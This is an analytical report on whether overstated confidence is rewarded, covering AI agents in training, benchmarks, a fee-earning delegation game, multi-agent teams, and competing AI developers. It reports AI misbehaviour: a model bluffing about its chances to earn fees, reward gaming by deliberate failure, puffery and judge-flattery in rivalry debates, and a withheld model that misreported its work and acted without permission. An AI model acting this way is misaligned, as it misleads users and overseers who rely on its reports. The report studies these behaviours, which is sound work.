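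Differences between men and women don't settle the matter either. In *The Cocksure Conundrum*, Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022) argue that men are more overconfident because women choosing partners have cared about qualities that are hard to see, such as the ability to gain resources. Dawson gives the same explanation but thinks men signal these qualities credibly, whereas Ronay and colleagues think men exaggerate them.

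Ronay and colleagues also suggest that overconfident people exploit the trust that justified confidence has earned. They compare them to some male fig wasps, whose jaws are 50% larger than expected for their body size. These males get into fewer fights and mate more often than typical males, but suffer more injuries when they do fight. It makes sense for rivals to fear large jaws as long as most wasps with them are dangerous.

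To tell the accounts apart, researchers could measure people's ability with several long tests and have observers judge it from samples of their work. Half of the observers would also watch each person talk about how well they expected to do. On the signalling account, these observers should judge ability more accurately than the others. If confidence mostly deceives, their judgements should be worse, or at least no better.

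The researchers could also tell a random half of the participants their true results and pay them to bluff by acting sure of themselves. If the bluffers persuaded observers just as well as equally able people who sincerely overrated themselves did, that would count against both accounts, because people could gain the same status without believing their own exaggerations.

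## Whether selection among AI agents rewards overstated confidence

A language model can state 95% confidence in answers it gets right half the time, whether or not it has anything like a belief about its own ability. The relevant questions for AI are therefore whether systems overstate their confidence and whether the people and programs that choose between them favour those that do.

Developers and users choose among AI systems at several points. Developers train a model by strengthening the kinds of answer that score well, compare versions on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and release the ones they prefer. Users then pick a product. Some products combine several agents (programs built on language models to carry out tasks) and may give some agents' answers more weight than others in the joint result.

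| Point of selection | Overstated confidence wins if |
|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Raters, or programs that imitate them, prefer a confident answer to an equally accurate cautious one, and confident errors cost too little to offset this |
| Benchmark scoring | A wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know", and developers choose models by these scores |
| Users' choice of product | Users prefer systems that sound sure and seldom check them, and the provider earns money from use rather than success |
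| Influence in a team | Other agents defer to the one that seems surest, and sureness is a poor guide to accuracy |

### Training on ratings

In one common method of training language models, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident answers, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and the language model can then learn to produce them.

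The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a cautious, accurate one because the confident answer looks more complete. The essay offers no measurements of its own. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) cites more direct evidence, a 2024 finding that standard reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence.

Even a slight preference of this kind can distort a model's stated confidence. Suppose that training penalises a stated confidence c by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right with probability p then scores best with c = p. If raters add a bonus of b × c for sounding sure, the best c becomes p + b/2. With b = 0.2, a model that is right 70% of the time scores best with a stated confidence of 80%. If confident errors carry no penalty, any bonus makes 100% the best stated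 confidence.

Developers can also reward underconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes, some favouring overconfidence and some underconfidence, and finds that models tend to develop the matching bias. This is good evidence that models state more or less confidence depending on which is rewarded.

Models trained to reason are usually rewarded just for right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this often makes calibration worse. But training on human ratings doesn't harm every measure of confidence. The same paper cites a finding that, in models trained on such ratings, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

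Rewarding calibration alone can backfire, because a model can give a wrong answer on purpose, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. In the example above, an honest attempt by a model with a 70% chance of success scores −0.21 on average, while deliberate failure scores 0. Adding one point for each correct answer fixes this, since the honest attempt then averages 0.49 and deliberate failure still scores 0. Other developers let the model decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training that penalizes wrong answers and treats declining as a legitimate choice.

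These methods also have difficulty teaching models to state low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% of their responses stated confidence below 50%. Their wrong answers came with high confidence too. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that score well, so if a model almost never states 40% confidence, there are few chances to reward it for doing so.

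Calibration rewards brought average confidence closer to accuracy in these experiments, but they didn't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time could match its average confidence to its accuracy by reporting 75% confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help anyone tell which answers were right.

### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

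*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one. A student who doesn't know an answer should guess. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that always guesses gets a higher score than an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure.

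In an invented example, each model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and guesses on the other 40 are right one time in ten. The cautious model scores 60. The guesser gets four more right and scores 64, with 36 wrong answers. If each error lost a point, the cautious model would still score 60 and the guesser would fall to 28.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Most of the popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade answers as simply right or wrong. Partial credit doesn't necessarily help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs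 at Scale* (2025) notes that WildBench, which grades on a ten-point scale, can still rank "I don't know" below an answer with minor fabrications.

Rewarding a model for guessing differs slightly from rewarding it for overstating its confidence. A grader who checks only the date could give the same point to "30 September" and to "30 September, but I'm guessing". This scoring encourages the model to answer without requiring it to sound sure. The guess misleads users only if the model leaves out the warning.

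Scoring is also not the only source of false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can correct such errors, but according to the scoring argument, developers have too little incentive to correct them fully.

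To test that incentive, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to respond if they disagreed. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the safeguard, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score when the prompt said an error costs a point |
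|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

With the ordinary prompt, the safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it lowered accuracy, the usual headline measure. A developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would therefore leave the safeguard out. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the safeguard raised every model's score. It also raised accuracy slightly when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, because the researchers then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer.

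This experiment measures the incentive but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate on this benchmark, so at least one developer doesn't choose which models to release by accuracy alone.

### An agent that earns a fee when the user delegates

Once a system is on the market, its provider may earn more if users rely on it more. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a two-round game. In each round, a user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), and reports one of those two figures. It gets the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

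The user gets 0.50 if she does the task herself. Delegating gives her an average of 0.75 (0.85 − 0.10) on an easy task and only 0.05 on a hard one. She should therefore delegate if the chance of success is above 60%. With honest reports, she would delegate all of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones.

The user can't observe whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able or less able. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent, and 20% are easy for a less able one. The user learns about both traits from the agent's reports and results, but she sees a result only if she delegates the task.

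Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium, because a strategic agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose the user expected even strategic agents to tell the truth. She would take every report of 85% to mean an easy task, and if the agent then failed, she would blame bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and lose no trust by failing. Because it would do so, the user can't reasonably expect strategic agents to tell the truth.

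In the last round, strategic agents have no later rounds to consider, so they always claim 85%. Whether the user still delegates depends on how many agents she thinks are honest. Suppose half are honest and, independently, half are able, so half of all tasks are easy. Honest agents claim 85% only on easy tasks, while strategic agents claim it on every task, so two thirds of these claims concern easy tasks. Tasks with an 85% claim therefore succeed 62% of the time, just enough for her to delegate. If only 20% of agents were honest, the rate would be 54%, and she would do all the work herself, including tasks the agent would probably have done well.

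### When reputation restrains bluffing

The prospect of a later fee discourages a strategic agent from bluffing in the first round only if a failure would make the user stop delegating to it. Suppose the user knows that strategic agents always bluff, and starts out 90% sure that this agent is honest and 90% sure that it is able. In the model, one failure after a high report lowers her belief in its honesty to 75%, and she keeps delegating. If both beliefs start at 50%, the same failure lowers her belief in its honesty to 13%, and she stops.

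In the first case, bluffing is free and the agent always does it. In the second, a bluff on a hard task brings today's fee but also an 85% chance of losing the next one. If δ is the weight the agent puts on today's fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next, bluffing every time pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't give up bluffing, since the user would then blame every failure on bad luck, and bluffing would be free again.

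Even patient agents may bluff a lot. Across the nine combinations of beliefs in which one failure would end the user's trust in the agent, a patient agent is predicted to bluff on an average of 57% of hard tasks, with a range of 14% to 93%. Making the agent even more patient doesn't lower this rate, although it can change how often the user forgives a failure. The user's trust can also make bluffing safe, because an agent whose reputation is secure has no reason to avoid it.

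In theory, an agent may report less confidence than it has. An agent that expects to fail may benefit if the user turns it down, because the user then doesn't see it fail. Making an easy task seem hard can also help the agent, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority and therefore treats low reported confidence as a good sign.

Paying agents only when they succeed wouldn't remove the incentive to bluff either. On a hard task, an agent that bluffed would still earn the fee 15% of the time, while one that told the truth would earn nothing. To remove the incentive, agents would also have to pay a fine when they fail. In a single round, a fine of about 18% of the fee is enough to make bluffing on a hard task unprofitable.

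### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt stated the rules, the user's current beliefs and the true chance of success, so misjudging its own ability couldn't explain any exaggeration by the model. Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed an 85% chance on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%. It almost never understated its chances, reporting them correctly on 98% of the easy tasks.

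The agent bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in situations where always bluffing was the only equilibrium. Its stated estimates help explain why. When the user was certain to accept a high report, it put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average, and it treated its reputation as fragile even when one failure couldn't damage it.

But the prompt also told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that such an agent's reports need not be true, and that it should maximise its fees. The experiment therefore shows that a model will overstate its chances when its instructions make this profitable, but not that models do so unasked. The rate of bluffing also varied with the prompt's wording. Of the five versions that Arghal and colleagues analysed, the one behind the 56% figure produced the least bluffing, and another produced 86%.

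A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which the model had to judge its own chances. It answered each question once normally and once as a player in the game.

| | Asked normally | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Right answers | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Right answers when confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

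The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 percentage points to 19.2. Only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence, and the rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The clearer harm is that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. In the game, 56% of the confidence reports were exactly 100%.

Bluffing can cancel out the benefit of having an agent. A user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If half of her tasks are easy, all agents bluff on 56% of the hard ones and she believes every report, then averaged over all tasks she gains 0.125 from the easy ones and loses 0.126 from the hard ones.

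Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the possible gains from delegation, averaged over a range of beliefs and with honest agents included. Of that loss, 71% would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover it. Neither figure is fully measured, because about two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assumed that the model would bluff every time instead of testing it.

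These experiments used a formula in place of a real user, so they don't show whether real users trust confident output more. Among human advisers, people preferred those who sounded certain, but they often bought advice from strangers and saw only a few results. Someone who uses the same coding assistant every day sees many of its failures and may learn to discount its confidence, or may stop checking its work because it is usually right.

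### Influence inside a team of agents

When several agents discuss a problem, the system may in effect choose among them by giving one agent's view more weight. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) studied teams of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions over five rounds. They used three language models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and sometimes gave agents a role, such as a doctor or a careless student.

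Each discussion was described with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. Each agent starts with probabilities for the possible answers. In each later round, its view is a mixture of that original view, its own latest view and the latest views of the others. An agent's stubbornness is the weight on its original view, and its influence is the share of the team's final view that comes from that original view.

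Suppose agent A always puts a weight of 0.8 on its original view and 0.2 on B's latest view, while B puts 0.2 on its own original view and 0.8 on A's latest. When they settle, A's original view makes up 95% of A's final view and 76% of B's, or about 86% on average. A has more influence because it moves less, even if its arguments are no better than B's.

In the experiments, influence was concentrated in a few agents and closely tracked stubbornness. More capable agents also tended to have more influence, but this link was weaker. The stronger link with stubbornness partly follows from how influence is defined, because an agent that gives its original view no weight has no influence, however capable it is.

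Agents that were more confident than their teammates gained more influence and were less likely to switch to the majority's answer. They also tended to be more competent, so deferring to them often made sense. When no agent had a special role, teams using GPT-5.4 Mini got 82.6% of questions right on one benchmark, compared with 80.4% when the researchers averaged the agents' original views. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that confident agents made their teams less accurate.

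These results provide little evidence about overstated confidence, though, because Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly an agent's original probabilities favoured one answer, not by how confident the agent said it was. The roles agents played changed how much influence they had, which Bause and colleagues take as a sign that seeming confident matters too. But an agent that plays a careless student may also give worse answers.

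Their mathematics shows how much error a team can tolerate if it follows its most confident member. Suppose one of three agents assigns the right answer a 90% probability, while the other two know nothing and spread their probabilities evenly over four options. Following one agent then beats averaging all three as long as the team picks the informed agent at least half the time. A confidently wrong agent would do more damage than one that knew nothing, so a team that included such agents would have to pick the informed one more often.

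### Rivalry and the type of judge

Agents may also change how they present themselves when they compete. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time debate under two sets of instructions. In the ordinary debate, the models worked on a task together. In the rival version, they were also told that only one agent could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In some debates, another model acted as a fair judge and commented on each proposal's quality after every round.

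Another language model scored the debaters' competitive behaviour, giving higher scores for more puffery (exaggerated claims about one's own proposal that nobody can check), inflammatory language, attacks on others and flattery.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Rivalry | Rivalry with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual searches | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
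| Open research questions | Factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Rivalry increased competitive behaviour in every task, and puffery was the most common form. The increase was largest in tasks with no clearly right answer, which fits the evidence from humans that confidence matters most when ability is hard to judge. A fair judge reduced the behaviour and partly restored factual accuracy in the open tasks, but accuracy in the factual searches fell by half when the judge was present. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative answers that difficult searches sometimes need.

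When the judge was biased, praising some agents and criticising others regardless of what they wrote, the debaters adapted to what seemed likely to win it over. They attacked one another less but flattered the judge far more, and two of them also exaggerated slightly more.

When the agents instead voted on which proposal was worst, competitive behaviour also fell. Their votes broadly matched the models' ranking on LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents voted mainly on quality. This is evidence against the idea that puffery wins, although some votes became more strategic in later rounds, with agents criticising rivals to save themselves.

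The experiment therefore shows that rivalry can lead agents to exaggerate, as it did human advisers, but it does not show that exaggeration is rewarded. Much of the effect may come from the wording of the threat. Two agents might not exaggerate at all in a commercial system that compares their work without telling them.

### How AI systems differ from people

Trivers argued that people come to believe their own exaggerations because liars give themselves away. A written confidence report can't reveal a lie through a trembling voice, so an AI system has less need to believe its exaggerations to be persuasive. gpt-oss-120b claimed 85% immediately after reading that its chance was 15%. This kind of mismatch can also appear when there is no fee to win. *Honesty over Accuracy* cites a finding that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often commit to a definite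 answer even when those steps contain doubts.

Developers can check for that gap by comparing a system's final claim with its written reasoning, or with signals inside the model that, as Kalai and colleagues note, help predict whether an answer is right. An employer cannot examine an applicant's private doubts this way.

An AI system's record is also easier to collect than a person's. Two systems can answer the same 4,000 questions, and a company can log every task it gives them. If a system gives 95% confidence on 1,000 logged tasks and gets 740 right, the company knows how often such claims are right to within about three percentage points. It can then adjust the system's next 95% claim far more reliably than a client could adjust a human adviser's claim after seeing six predictions. But the company has to record failures as well as sales, and the old record may not apply to the next version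 of the model.

Developers can also change how boldly a system acts without changing how it assesses itself. In Johnson and Fowler's contests, selection could make players bolder only by making them overrate themselves. A developer can instead tell a system when to act. If an error loses three points and a right answer earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and the developer can state that threshold in the prompt.

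In Kalai and colleagues' tests, the four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four had negative average scores without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

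## Whether competition among AI developers favours the overconfident

Competition among AI developers could favour overconfident companies in three ways. Leaders who overrate their chances may enter the race when others stay out, and invest more. Leaders who underrate the risks may release models sooner. Leaders who sound certain, whatever they privately believe, may win over investors and customers who mistake certainty for competence.

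### Betting on one's own success

AI companies have to pay for chips and data centres long before they know whether they will earn the money back. People who overrate themselves may make that bet more readily, just as overconfident people in Mayoral and colleagues' experiments were keener to compete for a leading role. But this is only an analogy. Heavy spending also isn't in itself a sign of overconfidence, because a big enough prize can justify a bet that will probably fail.

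In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the think tank CFG found both real advances and signs of a bubble, including inflated valuations and "AI washing" (exaggerated claims about using AI). A companion FAQ of the same name adds that big technology firms were investing hundreds of billions partly because demand exceeded what providers could supply.

Revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

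Even if investors are right on average, those who pay the most may be wrong. The bidder with the highest estimate wins an auction, and the highest of many honest estimates is usually too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

### When one developer is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that decisions to release a risky technology can go wrong in the same way. Suppose releasing a model would do more harm than good, and the true value of the release to society is −1. Each developer estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero.

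A developer working alone would go ahead only if it overestimated the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five developers could each release such a model and judged independently, all five would hold back 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one would go ahead 58% of the time. With ten developers, at least one would go ahead 82% of the time.

The developers in this example are unbiased and want what is best for society, but any that goes ahead has overestimated the value, by about 1.5 on average. Someone who studied only the harmful releases would find an overoptimistic developer behind every one, and might wrongly conclude that the industry attracts overconfident people.

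Developers can correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four, if the true values of possible releases also follow a bell curve around zero. If four developers all waited for an estimate above 1, at least one would release the harmful model 9% of the time instead of 50%. They would also hold back a few good models, since a model with a true value of +1 would be released 94% of the time instead of almost always.

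This correction depends on developers accepting that their own estimates may be wrong. Suppose one of the four is overprecise, so it trusts its estimate and releases whenever that estimate is above zero. The harmful release then happens 21% of the time, and in about three quarters of those cases the overprecise developer is among those that release. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, because those who allow for their own fallibility act more conservatively.

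The example also exaggerates the problem if developers use the same tests and make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five developers would release the harmful model no more often than one. Caution also isn't always better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group.

The unilateralist's curse helps explain which developer releases a harmful model, but not who gains from the release. An overoptimistic bidder in an auction pays for its own mistake, whereas the harm from a bad release falls on everyone. A formal model would need to include a prize for being first to show whether an overoptimistic developer would get ahead.

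### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting precautions.

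Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. It stops cutting precautions when the gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. The safety level is then

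s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the published formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Races between AI developers become more dangerous when there are more rivals, when there is more enmity between them, and when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

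The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking. They take it because a careful team would probably lose, so a race can end in disaster even if no one is overconfident. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work.

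### Adding an overconfident team

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider teams that misjudge themselves, but their model can be extended to include one. In a race between two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, with μ and e both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if both judge the risk correctly. Each then has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 25% chance of succeeding.

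Now suppose one team thinks its risk of causing a disaster is half what it really is. It therefore judges a safety level of 0.17 to be best. If its rival stays at 0.5, the overconfident team finishes first 78% of the time, but 83% of those wins end in disaster. Its chance of success falls from 25% to 13%, while its rival's falls to 11%. The overall chance of disaster rises from 50% to 76%.

The overconfident team has hurt its rival slightly more than itself. Overconfidence spread in some of Johnson and Fowler's contests for the same reason. A rival that noticed the change would do best to lower its own safety level to 0.39, so one team's mistake can make an accurate team less careful.

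Overrating one's capability has the opposite effect. When two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. A team with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.3 and wins 60% of the time. If it thinks its capability is 0.9, it chooses 0.45 and wins only 30% of the time, because it takes precautions suited to a more capable team. In this model, then, overconfidence helps a team win only when it takes the form of underrating danger. Evidence that developers overrate their own skill therefore wouldn't show that they release models recklessly.

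### Sounding certain to investors and customers

Investors who back an AI company often can't tell for years whether its plans will work. In small laboratory experiments, advisers' confidence had the most influence when clients got no feedback on the advisers' accuracy. Sounding certain may therefore help AI companies raise money, though this is an extrapolation from those experiments. The "AI washing" that CFG describes suggests that some companies expect to benefit from exaggerating, but it doesn't show that investors believe them. Customers are harder to fool than investors because they can try two models on the same task in an afternoon.

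Several AI leaders have made confident predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

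Both companies kept growing fast, so these wrong predictions did them no obvious commercial harm. The predictions may not have helped either, since customers may have paid for the products without caring what Amodei or Altman had forecast.

Todd judges company leaders more favourably, as "only a little" too optimistic, while superforecasters, the public and AI experts expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that something leaders expected in six months happened in six to 18 months. The two assessments are compatible because a yes-or-no score counts an event that arrives a few months late as a miss, just like one that never happens.

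Other forecasters made larger mistakes by being too cautious. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". So a bold claim isn't proof of overconfidence, even when most experts disagree with it.

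Company leaders may have known more than other forecasters, since they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They may also have been lucky, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate during 18 months of fast progress, just as a reckless manager looks skilled after a run of successes.

### Claims about risk

A company can forecast its models' abilities well and still underrate their dangers. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against human intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk from such misalignment "low", a step higher. Anthropic's claim had become less reassuring, whereas the competing advisers in Radzevick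 and Moore's market became surer over time. But Anthropic's models had become more capable, so the new claim could still understate the risk.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

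This criticism doesn't establish that Anthropic was overconfident. Its report used hedges such as "somewhat likely" and listed ways it could be wrong, including that the models might have hidden abilities. The review shows that a developer can reach a plausible conclusion on evidence too weak to support much confidence in it.

A clean safety record wouldn't prove that a developer had judged its risks correctly. Suppose a developer says that each of its releases has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, when the real figure is 5%. It would still have about a 60% chance of making ten releases without a catastrophe, compared with about 90% if its claim were right. Investors who favoured it for its safe record would often be rewarding an overconfident developer for good luck.

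Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Competition also gives AI companies a reason to withhold the records that outsiders would need to check their claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

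### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes choose caution over speed. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead without asking users for permission.

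Here a company held back a capable model after its own tests showed that users couldn't trust the model's reports about its work. The company may also have had a commercial reason, since an agent that misreports its work is a worse product. That supports the objection that safety and success don't always conflict. However, Zeff calls the decision rare, and another company could still release a similar model.

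OpenAI has also slowed down at an earlier stage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company statement, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the pause hurt it competitively, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Altman and Amodei had both joined calls that month for slower development.

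Leaders could sincerely ask for a slower race while still competing in it. Teams that judged the danger accurately in Armstrong and colleagues' model would want the same thing, because they would all be safer if everyone took more precautions, but each would lose out by doing so alone. Shared rules would help in that case, though leaders who underrated the danger might see no need for them.

### Scoring developers against outcomes

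To find out whether the industry rewards overconfidence, researchers would need dated forecasts from developers that are precise enough to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of a forecast with that precision. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By early March the estimate for one new model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative.

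Researchers can also score how far off a forecast was. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares real progress with its authors' own scenario and finds that measurable progress moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. A developer would be overconfident about capability if progress consistently moved at half the pace it predicted.

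Forecasts of risk should be scored separately, using events that happen often enough to count. For instance, a developer could predict how many of every 10,000 agent sessions will involve an attempt to get around monitoring. Outsiders could check that prediction within months, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Researchers could then compare these scores with later growth in funding and market share. Suppose two developers have equally good models and each forecasts ten milestones. One gives every milestone a 90% chance, the other 60%, and both reach six. If investors then gave more money to the developer that said 90%, and this happened across many such pairs, investors would be rewarding overconfidence. The forecasts have to come before the growth, because success can also make leaders overconfident and extra money can help a bold forecast come true.

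The small number of leading developers limits what such a comparison could show. With six companies, the correlation between overconfidence and growth would have to be above about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Researchers could add smaller companies, but they would have to include those that failed, because studying only the survivors would make bold bets look better than they were.

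Readers also can't tell from public forecasts whether leaders believe what they say or are saying what they want investors to hear. Private forecasts might help show the difference. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors with this access could ask staff to write down their forecasts before each test, then compare those forecasts with the company's public statements.
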